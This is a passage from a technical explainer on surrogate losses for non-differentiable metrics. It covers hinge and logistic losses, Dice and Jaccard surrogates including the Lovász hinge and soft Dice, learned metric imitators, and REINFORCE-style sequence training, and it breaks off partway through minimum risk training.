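# Surrogate losses for non-differentiable objectives and what is lost in the relaxation

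## Training losses and the measures they stand in for

A surrogate loss is a function that a machine learning algorithm minimizes during training in place of the measure people use to judge the finished model. The substitution is nearly universal. People judge a spam filter by how often it errs, a program that outlines tumours by how much its outline overlaps a doctor's, a translation system by how closely its output matches a human translation, and a system that writes code by whether the code passes its tests. Most such models learn by gradient descent, which needs a measure that changes smoothly as the model changes, and none of these measures does.

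The target loss, or metric, is the measure used to judge the final model. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) gives two reasons for training on a different loss: the target loss may be too computationally hard to optimize, or it may lack the smoothness that optimization algorithms need. A classifier's error rate is the simplest example of both problems.

### Why the error rate gives no gradient

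A model is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent calculates how quickly the loss would change as each weight changes. The list of these rates is the gradient. The algorithm then adjusts all the weights by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats the process.

A spam filter gives each message a real-valued score, and a decision rule turns the score into a prediction. In this example, the rule takes the score's sign, with +1 for spam and −1 for everything else. Message A is spam and scores 2.0. Message B is also spam but scores −0.5, so the filter lets it through. Message C is genuine and scores −1.5. One of the three predictions is wrong.

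A small change to the weights moves all three scores slightly. B's score is the closest to zero, at a distance of 0.5, so any change that moves each score by less than 0.5 leaves all three predictions unchanged. The error rate is also unchanged, so its slope is zero in every direction. When B's score crosses zero, the error rate jumps from one third to zero, and the slope is undefined there. He and Little (2023) state in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* that the gradient of the error count is zero everywhere it exists. The same is true of any metric that thresholds values, counts them or sorts them into bins.

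For small problems, one can search for the best weights directly instead of using gradients. An exact algorithm by He and Little does this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and take the sign. Its running time grows as N to the power D + 1, for N examples with D features each. With 150 examples, it takes 1.2 seconds in the worst case for 3 features, but for 100 features N to the power D + 1 is a 220-digit number. A much faster method is unlikely to exist because the problem is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient algorithms for a huge family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

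Accepting an approximate answer does not make the problem easy in general either. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) proved in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* that even when a simple rule of the form "these features present, those absent" fits 99 percent of the examples, finding a linear classifier that gets 51 percent right is NP-hard. Always predicting the more common class already gets at least 50 percent. These are worst-case results. When some linear rule separates the two classes perfectly, many algorithms find one quickly, and some milder kinds of label noise also leave the problem easy, but real data are not guaranteed to meet either condition.

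*Emulating Non-Differentiable Metrics via Knowledge-Guided Learning* (Quarenghi, Cotsakis and Beucler, 2026) describes the usual way to smooth the step, which is to replace it with an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) whose steepness depends on a "temperature". At a temperature of 1, the smoothed error on message B has a slope of about 0.24. At 0.01, the curve closely matches the true step, but the slope at B shrinks to about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, far too small to guide training. Getting a usable gradient therefore means accepting a less accurate copy of the error rate, because a faithful copy is as flat as the original. Mathematicians call replacing a hard problem with an easier, smoother one a relaxation.

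### Hinge loss, logistic loss and cross-entropy

The standard losses for classification depart further from the step. Zhang's *Convex Relexation of ERM* explains how to build them for empirical risk minimization (ERM), the practice of choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples. First, the model may output any real score instead of only +1 or −1. Averaging two scores gives another valid score, unlike averaging two yes-or-no classifiers, which does not give a classifier. The margin is the true label times the score, so it is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. The error is a step function of the margin, and a convex function that lies on or above the step replaces it.

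A function is convex when the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Such a function has no false valleys: a point that is lowest in its own neighbourhood is lowest overall. With m for the margin, the two classic choices are

- hinge loss: max(0, 1 − m)
- logistic loss: log(1 + exp(−m))

The hinge loss falls in a straight line until the margin reaches 1 and is zero from there on. The logistic loss never quite reaches zero, so training can always lower it a little further by making a correct score more extreme. Here is what happens to the three messages as B's score rises and the other two stay put:

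| Average over A, B and C | B at −0.5 | B at −0.4 | B at +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Hinge loss | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Logistic loss | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

Both surrogates fall during the first small step, while the error rate stays the same. They also lie above the zero-one loss, so the error rate on the training set can never exceed the average surrogate loss, as *Supervised Classification* (2017) explains. A low surrogate loss therefore guarantees a low training error rate. (The logistic loss needs base-2 logarithms for this; with natural ones it is only 0.69 at a margin of zero, where the zero-one loss is 1.) But the guarantee can be very loose, because a single spam message with a score of −30 adds 31 to the total hinge loss and only one mistake to the error count. The surrogates are convex in the scores, but a neural network's scores depend on its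 weights in a complicated way. The loss as a function of the weights has local minima above the global minimum, so the surrogate supplies gradients but doesn't guarantee that training will reach the lowest loss.

With more than two classes, the usual surrogate is cross-entropy. The model produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). *Is Softmax Loss All You Need?* (2026) gives the loss as −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. With two classes, cross-entropy is the logistic loss applied to the difference between the two scores. Language models also train on cross-entropy, with each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary as a class and the next token in the text as the correct class.

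All the averages so far are taken over training examples. Users care about the expected risk, which is the average loss over the whole population the examples came from. Some of this risk is unavoidable. If one in ten messages with identical wording is spam and the rest are genuine, no filter can get below 10 percent error on them. Excess risk is the amount above the lowest achievable risk, so a filter with 13 percent error on those messages has an excess risk of 3 percentage points.

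### Overlap scores and BLEU

Many targets are more complex than an error rate. In image segmentation, where a model marks an object's pixels, the common metrics measure overlap between two regions. The Dice score is by far the most widely used in medical imaging, according to *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021).

Suppose a tumour fills a 2 by 2 square in an image of 4 by 4 pixels. A model predicts a square of the same size, but one column too far to the right, so the two squares share 2 pixels. The Dice score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas: 2 × 2 / (4 + 4) = 0.5. The Jaccard index, also called intersection over union or IoU, is the shared area divided by the total area the squares cover: 2 / 6, or about 0.33. Both range from 0 to 1. Jaccard equals Dice / (2 − Dice), which increases with Dice, so on a single image both measures always rank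 two predictions in the same order.

The misplaced square and a blank prediction, which misses the whole tumour, each get 4 of the 16 pixels wrong, an error rate of 25 percent. The Dice score is 0.5 for the square and 0 for the blank prediction.

This example also shows why Dice does not split into a sum over pixels. An error rate does, because each pixel counts as 0 or 1 regardless of the others. Correcting one pixel in the left column of the tumour, which both predictions miss, raises Dice from 0 to 0.4 for the blank prediction but from 0.5 to 0.67 for the misplaced square. The effect of a pixel on the score depends on all the others, so Dice cannot be calculated by adding a fixed value for each pixel. Huang, Zhai and colleagues (2019) call such measures non-decomposable in *Addressing the Loss-Metric Mismatch with Adaptive Loss Alignment*, and count precision and recall among them. Precision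 is the share of a model's positive predictions that are right, recall is the share of actual positives that it finds, and Dice is their harmonic mean.

BLEU, a metric for machine translation, compares a system's output with one or more human translations. It calculates the share of the output's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, that also occur in the human translations. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the output is too short. Researchers usually pool the counts over a whole test set. Because BLEU counts sequences, a word's effect on the score depends largely on the words around it. Words also cannot vary by small amounts, so BLEU has no gradient with respect to the output words.

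### Four places where something can be lost

A model can reach a low surrogate loss and still perform poorly, possibly because the surrogate and the target have different optima. Weather models often train on squared error, and Quarenghi and colleagues attribute blurry rainfall maps to such smooth surrogates. Suppose a storm will drop 10 millimetres of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 5 millimetres for both. If the target is the area under heavy rain, defined as more than 8 millimetres, that forecast is always wrong, because it includes no heavy rain and one town always gets it. More data and a larger model would only bring the forecast closer to 5 millimetres for each town. Theorists call a surrogate consistent if it rules out this mismatch, meaning that driving its excess risk to zero, over all possible functions, also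 drives the target's excess risk to zero.

Even when a surrogate has the right optimum, lowering it may improve the target only slowly. Raising message A's score from 2 to 5 lowers the average logistic loss from 0.43 to 0.39, about twice the gain from nudging B, but has no effect on the error rate. Consistency concerns only the optimum. *Value-Monotonicity Matters* (2026) criticizes earlier results on ranking losses for describing where the surrogate is lowest but not how its value relates to the metric during training. Pu, Lian and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Surrogates*, add that finite data, limited model capacity and difficult optimization usually keep real training away from the optimum, so the relationship before the optimum is what matters.

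The model class, meaning the set of functions a given model can represent, may also be too small to contain the optimum. Suppose a model only multiplies one feature x by a weight w and takes the sign. Two examples have x = 1 and label +1, one has x = −1 and label −1, and an outlier has x = −10 and label +1. Any positive w misclassifies only the outlier, giving an error rate of 25 percent, the lowest possible for this model. The hinge loss, however, is lowest at w = −0.1, where the model gets only the outlier right and its error rate is 75 percent. The same loss would not have harmed a model able to fit all four points. Zhong therefore considers consistency over all possible functions irrelevant when the actual model class is smaller.

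Finally, the metric itself may fail to measure what people want. Suppose a scan shows an old lesion of 1,000 pixels and a new one of 10. A model that traces the old lesion perfectly and misses the new one gets a Dice score of 0.995, yet for a doctor monitoring a cancer, the new lesion may be the most important finding. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, warn against this use of Dice and also warn that the score does not show whether a boundary is correct. They asked the organizers of 138 image-analysis competitions why they had chosen their metrics, and in 24 percent of the competitions the choice was based on common practice in the field. Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein (2025), in *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation*, attribute much of medical AI's failure to reach the clinic to flawed validation,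 though this is an expert judgement and not a measurement.

The surrogate gap is the performance on the metric lost to a wrong optimum, slow transfer and too small a model class. The metric gap is the difference between what the metric rewards and what its users wanted, and improving the surrogate cannot close it. Existing names make the two easy to confuse. Huang and colleagues' "loss-metric mismatch" is a surrogate gap, whereas Pu and colleagues' "metric mismatch" is mostly a metric gap, in which a recommender system improves on a metric computed from stored data but does no better with live users. Their example is a system that gets better at ordering items far down its list while the top results, which people actually click, get worse.

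### What proofs, experiments and training reports can show

A proof about a surrogate can cover every possible distribution of data, but only under its stated assumptions. The classical consistency theorems allow the model to be any function and describe a limit that no training run reaches. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says that theory can sometimes tie a surrogate to the error rate, but that in general people use these losses as heuristics and judge them by trial and error. A proof also cannot measure the metric gap unless somebody first writes down what the users wanted as a formula.

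In a controlled experiment on one task, a researcher trains the same model on the same data with two losses and compares the results on the metric. Any difference beyond the noise between runs then comes from the loss. Without that comparison, the cause is harder to identify. Huang and colleagues, for instance, trained a classifier ten times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and plotted cross-entropy on the training images beside the error rate on the test images. The curves differ in shape and in noise, but part of the difference may be ordinary failure to generalize from training images to new ones, which can happen with any loss. It is also unclear how far a result on small photographs applies to work on translation or tumours.

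Reports from large training runs describe full-sized models with actual users, trained with optimization strong enough to expose weaknesses in a metric that a small experiment would never reach. But they usually lack a controlled comparison. Training one of these models takes months and a great deal of money, so developers seldom train a second one that differs only in its loss, and the data, architecture and training objective tend to change together from one model to the next. Such a report can show that a failure happened at scale, and often what it looked like, but not how much of it the loss caused.

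## Lovász, soft Dice and learned substitutes for set-based metrics

The Jaccard index and the Dice score do not split into a sum over pixels, so a surrogate for them should make the penalty for one pixel depend on the others. Researchers can build such a surrogate by extending the metric from sets of wrong pixels to real-valued errors or, more simply, by putting predicted probabilities into the metric's formula. When the formula cannot accept probabilities, they train a second network to approximate the metric, or adjust an ordinary loss according to its effect on the metric.

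### The Jaccard loss as a submodular function

The Jaccard loss is 1 minus the Jaccard index, so a perfect prediction scores 0. Once the true labels are fixed, the loss depends only on which pixels the model gets wrong. Suppose the object, or foreground, has m pixels. The model misses n of them and wrongly marks p background pixels. The two regions then share m − n pixels and together cover m + p, so the loss is

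1 − (m − n) / (m + p) = (n + p) / (m + p)

A set function is submodular if adding an element never raises its value by more when the set is larger. That is, if the set B lies inside the set A and x is outside both, then l(B ∪ {x}) − l(B) ≥ l(A ∪ {x}) − l(A). Yu and Blaschko (2015), in *The Lovász Hinge*, proved that the Jaccard loss has this property by checking each kind of mistake. Suppose the foreground has m pixels, of which n are missed, and p background pixels are wrongly marked as foreground. Missing another foreground pixel raises the loss by 1 / (m + p), and wrongly marking another background pixel raises it by (m − n) / ((m + p)(m + p + 1)). Neither amount grows as n or p increases. For a tumour of 4 pixels, the first missed pixel raises the loss by 1/4 if no background pixels are wrongly marked, but by only 1/6 if two are.

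The Dice loss is not submodular. With two foreground pixels and no false positives, missing one pixel raises the loss from 0 to 1/3, and missing the other raises it from 1/3 to 1, so the second mistake adds more to the loss than the first. Yu and Blaschko list the F1 loss, which is another name for the Dice loss, as non-submodular. Their construction therefore applies to Jaccard but not directly to Dice, even though the two measures rank predictions for a single image in the same order.

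### The Lovász hinge

A pixel is either in the set of mistakes or outside it, and gradient descent needs something in between. The Lovász extension, which the mathematician László Lovász described in 1983, turns a function of sets into a function of real-valued errors. Yu and Blaschko applied it to each pixel's hinge error, max(0, 1 − margin), and called the result the Lovász hinge. The calculation has three steps:

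1. Sort the pixels from the largest error to the smallest.
2. Add them to the set of mistakes one at a time in that order, and record how much each one raises the Jaccard loss.
3. Multiply each pixel's error by its increment and add up the products.

In an example image of three pixels, pixels 1 and 2 are foreground and pixel 3 is background. The model's scores are 0.8, −0.5 and −0.1, which give margin errors of 0.2, 1.5 and 0.9.

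| Pixel, in sorted order | Error | Jaccard loss of the set so far | Increment | Error × increment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.067 |

The surrogate is the sum of the last column, 0.967. Only pixel 2's score has the wrong sign, so the true Jaccard loss is 0.5. The two losses are equal when every error is 0 or 1. A misclassified pixel has a hinge error of at least 1, so the surrogate is never below the true loss.

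The increments are also the gradient with respect to the errors. Raising pixel 2's score by 0.1 cuts its error to 1.4 and lowers the surrogate by 0.05. Each pixel's weight depends on the order of the errors, so pixel 3 would get 1/3 instead of 1/6 if it had the largest error. An ordinary average of the three hinge errors would give every pixel a weight of 1/3 in any order. If the set loss just counts wrong pixels, all the increments are equal and the Lovász hinge becomes the ordinary hinge loss.

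The surrogate is convex because the sorted order gives the largest total of any order. For a fixed order the increments are constants, so the total is a linear function of the errors, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. In the example, the sorted order gives 0.967 and the other five give between 0.75 and 0.867. Swapping two neighbouring pixels so that the one with the larger error comes first never lowers the total, because submodularity makes each pixel's increment at least as large in the earlier position, and the swap therefore shifts weight from the smaller error to the larger. Without submodularity the total could fall, and the Lovász extension would not be convex.

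The surrogate is convex in the pixel scores as well as in the errors, because each hinge error is convex in its pixel's score and the increments are never negative (an extra mistake never lowers the Jaccard loss). As with the ordinary hinge loss, this does not make the surrogate convex in a neural network's weights.

The main practical advance of the Lovász hinge was speed. Earlier convex surrogates for such losses, margin rescaling and slack rescaling, require a search at every training step for the labelling of the whole image that most violates a constraint. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2 to the power 10,000 labellings, and Yu and Blaschko note that the search is NP-hard when the loss is submodular. The Lovász hinge needs only a sort, which takes time proportional to p log p for p pixels, and one pass through the sorted list. Running counts of missed and falsely marked pixels make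 each increment quick to calculate.

Minimizing a convex surrogate can still fail to minimize the target loss. In *Structured Prediction with Abstention via the Lovász Hinge*, Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Nueve (2025) proved that the Lovász hinge is inconsistent unless each mislabeled pixel adds a fixed amount to the target loss, a condition the Jaccard loss does not meet.

### Lovász-Softmax

In *The Lovász-Softmax loss*, Berman, Rannen Triki and Blaschko (2017) adapted the construction to networks that assign each pixel to one of many classes. They kept the sorting of the errors and the increments but replaced the hinge errors with errors in the softmax probabilities. If the network gives a pixel probability p for a class, the pixel's error for that class is 1 − p if it belongs to the class and p otherwise. The loss is the Lovász extension averaged over the classes.

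Suppose the network gives the three pixels foreground probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.45. The errors are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.45. Their order is the same as before, so the increments are too, and the loss for the foreground class is 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.45 × 1/6 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.408. With a threshold at 0.5, pixel 2 is still the only mistake and the true Jaccard loss is still 0.5. Lovász-Softmax can therefore fall below the true loss, which the Lovász hinge cannot. It also loses the hinge's convexity in the scores, because for a single pixel it follows the S-shaped curve of the softmax. Its advantages are that no error exceeds 1, so one badly misclassified pixel cannot dominate the loss, and that the loss approaches the true Jaccard loss as the network becomes more confident.

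The choice of which pixels to pool matters as much as the formula. Pascal VOC, a competition on outlining 20 kinds of object in photographs, calculates the Jaccard index for each class over all the test images together. A training step covers only a few images, and averaging the index over images or batches does not generally give the pooled index. If the network labels one pixel as bicycle in an image that contains no bicycle, the image's Jaccard loss for that class rises from 0 to 1, while the pooled index barely changes. Berman and colleagues found that training on the index for each image or each batch generally gave a worse pooled index than training with cross-entropy. They got an improvement only after restricting the average to the classes present in each batch.

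### Soft Dice

Soft Dice skips the theory of set functions. Write yᵢ for the true label of pixel i, either 0 or 1, and xᵢ for the predicted probability that the pixel is foreground. The soft Dice loss is the ordinary formula with probabilities in place of predicted labels:

1 − 2 Σ xᵢyᵢ / (Σ xᵢ + Σ yᵢ)

For the same three pixels, the labels are (1, 1, 0) and the probabilities are (0.9, 0.4, 0.45). The soft overlap is 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. The probabilities sum to 1.75 and the labels to 2, so the soft Dice loss is 1 − 2.6 / 3.75 = 0.307. Thresholding the probabilities at 0.5 gives the prediction (1, 0, 0), whose hard Dice loss is 1 − 2/3 = 0.333. If pixel 2's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.45, the soft loss falls to 0.289 but the hard loss does not change, so the soft loss provides a gradient where the hard loss is flat.

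With this shortcut, the loss is no longer convex, even as a function of the probabilities. Take one foreground pixel with a probability of 1 and one background pixel whose probability varies. The loss is 0 when the background pixel is at 0, 0.2 when it is at 0.5, and 0.333 when it is at 1. In a convex function, the middle value could not exceed the average of the two ends, which is 0.167. For a single image, the loss still has no local minima that are not global, because it only rises or only falls along any straight line through the probabilities. But training averages the loss over many images that share one set of weights. Averaging convex functions keeps them convex, but averaging these ratios can create local minima that are not global, even for a simple model.

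Soft Dice is more sensitive to rare foreground than cross-entropy is. Suppose a lesion fills 10 of an image's 10,000 pixels, and a network gives every pixel a foreground probability of 0.01. The average cross-entropy is only 0.015, because the network is nearly right on the 9,990 background pixels, which dominate the average. The soft Dice loss is 0.998, close to the worst possible value. Background pixels with a probability of 0 contribute nothing to the Dice formula, so adding more of them does not reduce the loss from a missed lesion.

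Soft Dice's appeal and its main weakness both come from its gradient. *Towards High-Quality Image Segmentation* (2026) points out that the Dice gradient at a pixel depends on the pixel's true label and on totals over the whole image, but not on the prediction at that pixel. In the three-pixel example, the two foreground pixels get the same gradient, −0.35, although one is predicted at 0.9 and the other at 0.4. With cross-entropy, the gradient would be more than twice as large at the 0.4 pixel as at the 0.9 pixel.

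The network, however, outputs a score, which a sigmoid turns into a probability x, and the slope of the sigmoid, x(1 − x), multiplies the gradient. For a foreground pixel to which the network gives a probability of 0.01, that factor is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for an undecided pixel. The network's most confident mistakes therefore have almost no influence on training, as *Beyond scalar losses* (2026) also finds. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because its gradient with respect to the score is x − y, which is −0.99 for the same pixel. Adding the two losses keeps the gradient large for confident mistakes while still rewarding overlap. According to *Towards High-Quality Image Segmentation*, this sum is the most common choice in medical imaging.

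### Dice losses for labels that experts dispute

Soft Dice also pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. With the other pixels fixed, the loss either only rises or only falls as one pixel's probability goes from 0 to 1, so it is lowest at 0 or 1. This does little harm if users want only an outline, but it is a defect if they want calibrated probabilities, which match observed frequencies, or if the labels are fractions.

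Fractional labels, usually called soft labels, arise when doctors disagree. If half of them include a boundary pixel in a tumour, the natural label is 0.5. For that pixel alone, the soft Dice loss is 0.5 when the model predicts 0.5 and 0.33 when it predicts 1, so the loss rewards false certainty. Wang, Popordanoska and colleagues (2023), in *Dice Semimetric Losses*, note that losses built on the Lovász extension cannot handle soft labels either. Their remedy measures disagreement directly:

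Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ| / (Σ xᵢ + Σ yᵢ)

When every label is 0 or 1, this formula equals soft Dice, and the three-pixel example again gives 1.15 / 3.75 = 0.307. For the disputed pixel, the new loss is zero at 0.5 and positive elsewhere. The loss is called a "semimetric" because it behaves like a distance. It is symmetric, is zero only when prediction and label agree, and satisfies a weakened form of the triangle inequality.

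The benefit depends on labels that record the disagreement. Wang and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of this loss and cross-entropy, using seven tasks in which several experts had outlined the same scans. Replacing the majority vote with a weighted average of the experts' outlines raised the mean Dice score from 76.8 to 79.9 percent and halved the calibration error. Both sides of that comparison used the same loss, but in a separate test with soft labels, the semimetric loss also clearly beat soft Dice.

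An older variant of soft Dice squares the terms in the denominator, which also puts the minimum for the disputed pixel at 0.5. Wang and colleagues describe it as less common and less accurate in practice, but *Polynomial Dice Loss for Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) still builds on it. That paper treats the labels and predictions as two vectors, splits the squared version into a part for their lengths and a part for the angle between them, and expands the angle part into a polynomial with adjustable coefficients. More radically, *Beyond scalar losses* alters the gradients themselves to get calibrated probabilities.

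### Networks that imitate a metric

For some metrics, there is no obvious way to insert a probability. Edit distance, a common measure for systems that read text in photographs, is the smallest number of letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn the predicted word into the correct one. A computer finds it by searching through possible edits. Models usually train on cross-entropy for each letter, which can differ greatly between two wrong readings with the same edit distance.

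Patel, Hodaň and Matas (2020), in *Learning Surrogates via Deep Embedding*, trained a second network to imitate the metric. This network maps the prediction and the correct answer to two points, and the distance between them estimates the metric. The network's training loss has one term for the squared difference between the estimate and the true metric, and another that keeps the slope of the estimate close to 1 so that the gradients stay a useful size. The method requires only the metric's value for each pair of prediction and correct answer, not its gradient.

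They first trained a text reader on cross-entropy for 300,000 steps. For another 20,000 steps, they alternated between updating the imitation and updating the reader, keeping the other fixed each time. Across seven test sets, the total edit distance fell by 10 to 40 percent for a simpler reader and by 2 to 21 percent for a stronger one. Some of the gain may come from the additional training rather than the new loss.

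They also built a learned surrogate for the Jaccard index of rotated boxes around words, and compared three sources of training data for it. The text detector had an F1 score of 77.37 percent before tuning.

| Data for training the imitation | Error of the imitation | Detector's F1 after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly generated boxes | High | 74.81 |
| The detector's own boxes | About ten times lower | 77.98 |
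| Both | About ten times lower | 80.66 |

A learned surrogate trained only on the detector's own boxes matched the metric closely but barely helped. For edit distance, one trained the same way also fitted well but brought no improvement. Patel and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted to the outputs the model already produced. A gradient describes how the surrogate's value changes when the outputs change slightly, so a surrogate can be accurate at every point it has seen and still have a gradient that points the wrong way. For example, adding 0.01 × sin(1000x) to a function never changes its value by more than 0.01, but it changes the slope by up to 10.

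Patel (2023) later reported, in *Neural Network Training and Non-Differentiable Objective Functions*, that leaving out training examples that were hard for the learned surrogate improved the text recognition model's total edit distance by 11.2 percent on average.

Training on a loosely fitted surrogate can make the true metric worse. In *Relational Surrogate Loss Learning*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) ran a toy experiment that used a network with random weights as the metric. Because this metric has gradients, they could compare training on a surrogate with training on the metric itself. They fitted the surrogate to a limited number of the metric's values, and its errors remained large. When they then adjusted input data to lower the surrogate's output, the true metric got worse, whereas training directly on the metric improved it.

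A loss only has to put predictions in the same order as the metric does, so ReLoss, a learned surrogate, is trained to match the metric's ranking rather than its values. Training maximizes Spearman's rank correlation between the two, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Ranking has no usable gradient either, so training uses a smooth approximation of it. ReLoss needs training only once per task. On human pose estimation, which locates joints in photographs, the usual squared error had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the metric, and ReLoss reached 0.86.

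The gains in the metrics were much smaller. The share of correctly located joints rose from 85.0 to 86.1 percent with one standard model. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 94.32 percent with cross-entropy to 94.57 percent with ReLoss, while a learned loss of the same design, trained to match the metric's values, reached 94.11 percent. These ReLoss results came from adding it to the usual loss. It did worse on its own, reaching 93.82 percent on CIFAR-10 and 75.9 percent on ImageNet, where cross-entropy reached 76.5 percent. Agreement in rank over a sample of predictions evidently does not guarantee good gradients throughout training.

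Researchers still train networks to imitate metrics that are hard to smooth by hand. *From Evaluation to Optimization* (2025) describes their use in speech enhancement, the task of cleaning up noisy speech. A network called Quality-Net receives a degraded recording and the clean original and predicts PESQ, a standard score of speech quality. The speech-enhancement model then trains to raise the predicted score. Quarenghi and colleagues call this approach neural emulation and used it in 2026 to build a loss for weather images.

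### Adjusting a loss by its effect on validation scores

Adaptive loss alignment, which Huang and colleagues introduced in their 2019 work on the loss-metric mismatch, learns how to adjust the parameters of an ordinary loss during training instead of imitating the metric. For classification, the parameters form a table with one entry for each pair of classes, initially set so that the loss is equivalent to cross-entropy. Raising the entry for cats and dogs makes the loss more tolerant of confusing the two.

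A small controller network sets the entries. Every 200 training steps, it takes as input recent results on validation images, which the main model does not train on, and raises or lowers each entry by 0.1 or leaves it unchanged. The main model then continues training with the new loss, and the controller receives a reward of +1 if the metric on the validation images improves and −1 if not. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded adjustments more likely. Ten models train in parallel and share one controller, which gives it more experience to learn from.

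On CIFAR-10, the error rate of a ResNet-32, a standard image classifier, fell from 7.51 percent with fixed cross-entropy to 6.79 percent. With random changes to the table it was 8.23 percent, so the controller had learned useful changes. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision at every level of recall, improved far more, from 84.6 percent with cross-entropy to 94.9 percent. However, an earlier loss designed by hand for that metric had already reached 94.2 percent.

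Only part of these gains can come from closing the surrogate gap. When Huang and colleagues rewarded the controller for lowering cross-entropy on the training set, the controller reached lower values than direct minimization did. The surrogate and the target were the same function there, so the improvement came from easier optimization. Rewards based on the validation metric reduced test error further, which is consistent with a real mismatch between surrogate and target, but the experiment does not show how much of the total gain came from each cause.

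*Optimizing Black-box Metrics with Adaptive Surrogates* (Jiang, Adigun and colleagues, 2020) adjusts the surrogate more transparently. It assumes that the metric is roughly an unknown increasing function of a few convex losses, for example the average hinge loss on positive examples and the average on negative ones. A few trials are enough to estimate how the metric responds to two losses, whereas estimating its response to millions of weights is impractical. The algorithm perturbs the model slightly, records the changes in the metric and the losses, and works out which loss is more worth lowering. It then looks for weights that achieve the desired reduction. The paper proves that this process approaches a point where small changes to the losses no longer help, up to an error that depends on how well the chosen losses can account for the metric. The proof requires losses that are convex in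 the model's weights, which excludes neural networks.

*AlignedHPO* (2026) adjusts the settings of a training loss by following the gradient of a validation score, so it needs a smooth approximation of the validation metric. One of its target metrics is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The method replaces each yes-or-no comparison between two examples with a sigmoid. As with the smoothed error rate, a steeper sigmoid makes the approximation more accurate but its gradient less useful.

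## Training on whole outputs by sampling

Learned surrogates approximate a metric so that training can follow the approximation's gradient. Sampling removes the need for a surrogate. A model that writes sentences assigns a probability to every possible output, and these probabilities vary smoothly with the weights even when the metric does not. If the model samples its output from these probabilities, its average score also varies smoothly with the weights, and training can raise it using only the scores of the sampled outputs.

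### The gradient of an expected score

*Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the idea with a model that can translate a sentence in only three ways, which score 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, its expected score is 0.50. Changing the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 raises it to 0.83. The scores stay fixed, so training does not require their derivatives.

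In general, let p(y) be the probability of output y and r(y) its score, which reinforcement learning calls a reward. The expected reward is J = Σ p(y) r(y). Only p depends on the weights, so with ∇ for the gradient,

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇p(y)

A real model has too many outputs for this sum. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words. But the gradient of log p is ∇p / p, so ∇p = p ∇log p, and therefore

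∇J = Σ p(y) r(y) ∇log p(y)

The gradient of the expected reward is an average over outputs drawn from the model, so a few samples are enough to estimate it. REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, samples an output, multiplies the gradient of its log-probability by its reward, and takes a step in that direction. Each step is a cross-entropy step that treats the sampled output as the correct answer, scaled by the reward.

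The estimate is unbiased but noisy. Suppose a model chooses between output A, with a reward of 0.9, and output B, with a reward of 0.8. The probability of A is the sigmoid of a single number s and is currently 0.5. The slope of the log-probability with respect to s is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The true gradient of the expected reward is 0.025, but a sample of A gives an estimate of 0.45 and a sample of B gives −0.40. These average to the true gradient, but both are far from it and the second has the wrong sign.

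Subtracting a constant, or baseline, from every reward reduces the noise. With a baseline of 0.85, A gives 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 and B gives −0.05 × −0.5 = 0.025, so every sample now gives the exact gradient. In larger problems a baseline removes only part of the noise. It never changes the average, because a baseline b contributes

Σ p(y) b ∇log p(y) = b ∇Σ p(y) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The proof requires only that b does not depend on the sampled output.

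The expected reward is still a relaxation. For a yes-or-no classifier that samples its label from its predicted probabilities, the expected error is the sigmoid-smoothed error rate at a temperature of 1. Its slope is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right label, so it is nearly zero for confident mistakes, as with soft Dice. Many systems output their most probable answer rather than a sampled one, so the average reward that training raises can differ from the score users get.

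### Minimum risk training and its relatives

REINFORCE learns from differences in reward, so it makes little progress while every sample is bad. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) could not get it to converge in a reasonable time from random weights on summarization, translation or image captioning. Their remedy, MIXER, first trains the model on cross-entropy, then applies REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each sentence and cross-entropy to the rest. The REINFORCE part is extended in stages until it covers the whole sentence.

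This schedule also addresses what Ranzato and colleagues call exposure bias. In cross-entropy training, the model always predicts the next word of human-written text, but in use it must continue its own text, including any mistakes. Sampling exposes the model to its own mistakes during training.

Minimum risk training compares many samples for each sentence. Let Δ(y) be the loss of translation y, for example minus its BLEU score. The risk is the expected loss over all possible translations, which is again too large a sum. Shen and colleagues draw up to 100 translations from the model, remove duplicates, add the human translation, and compute the risk over this set alone:

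R = Σ Q(y) Δ(y), where Q(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α

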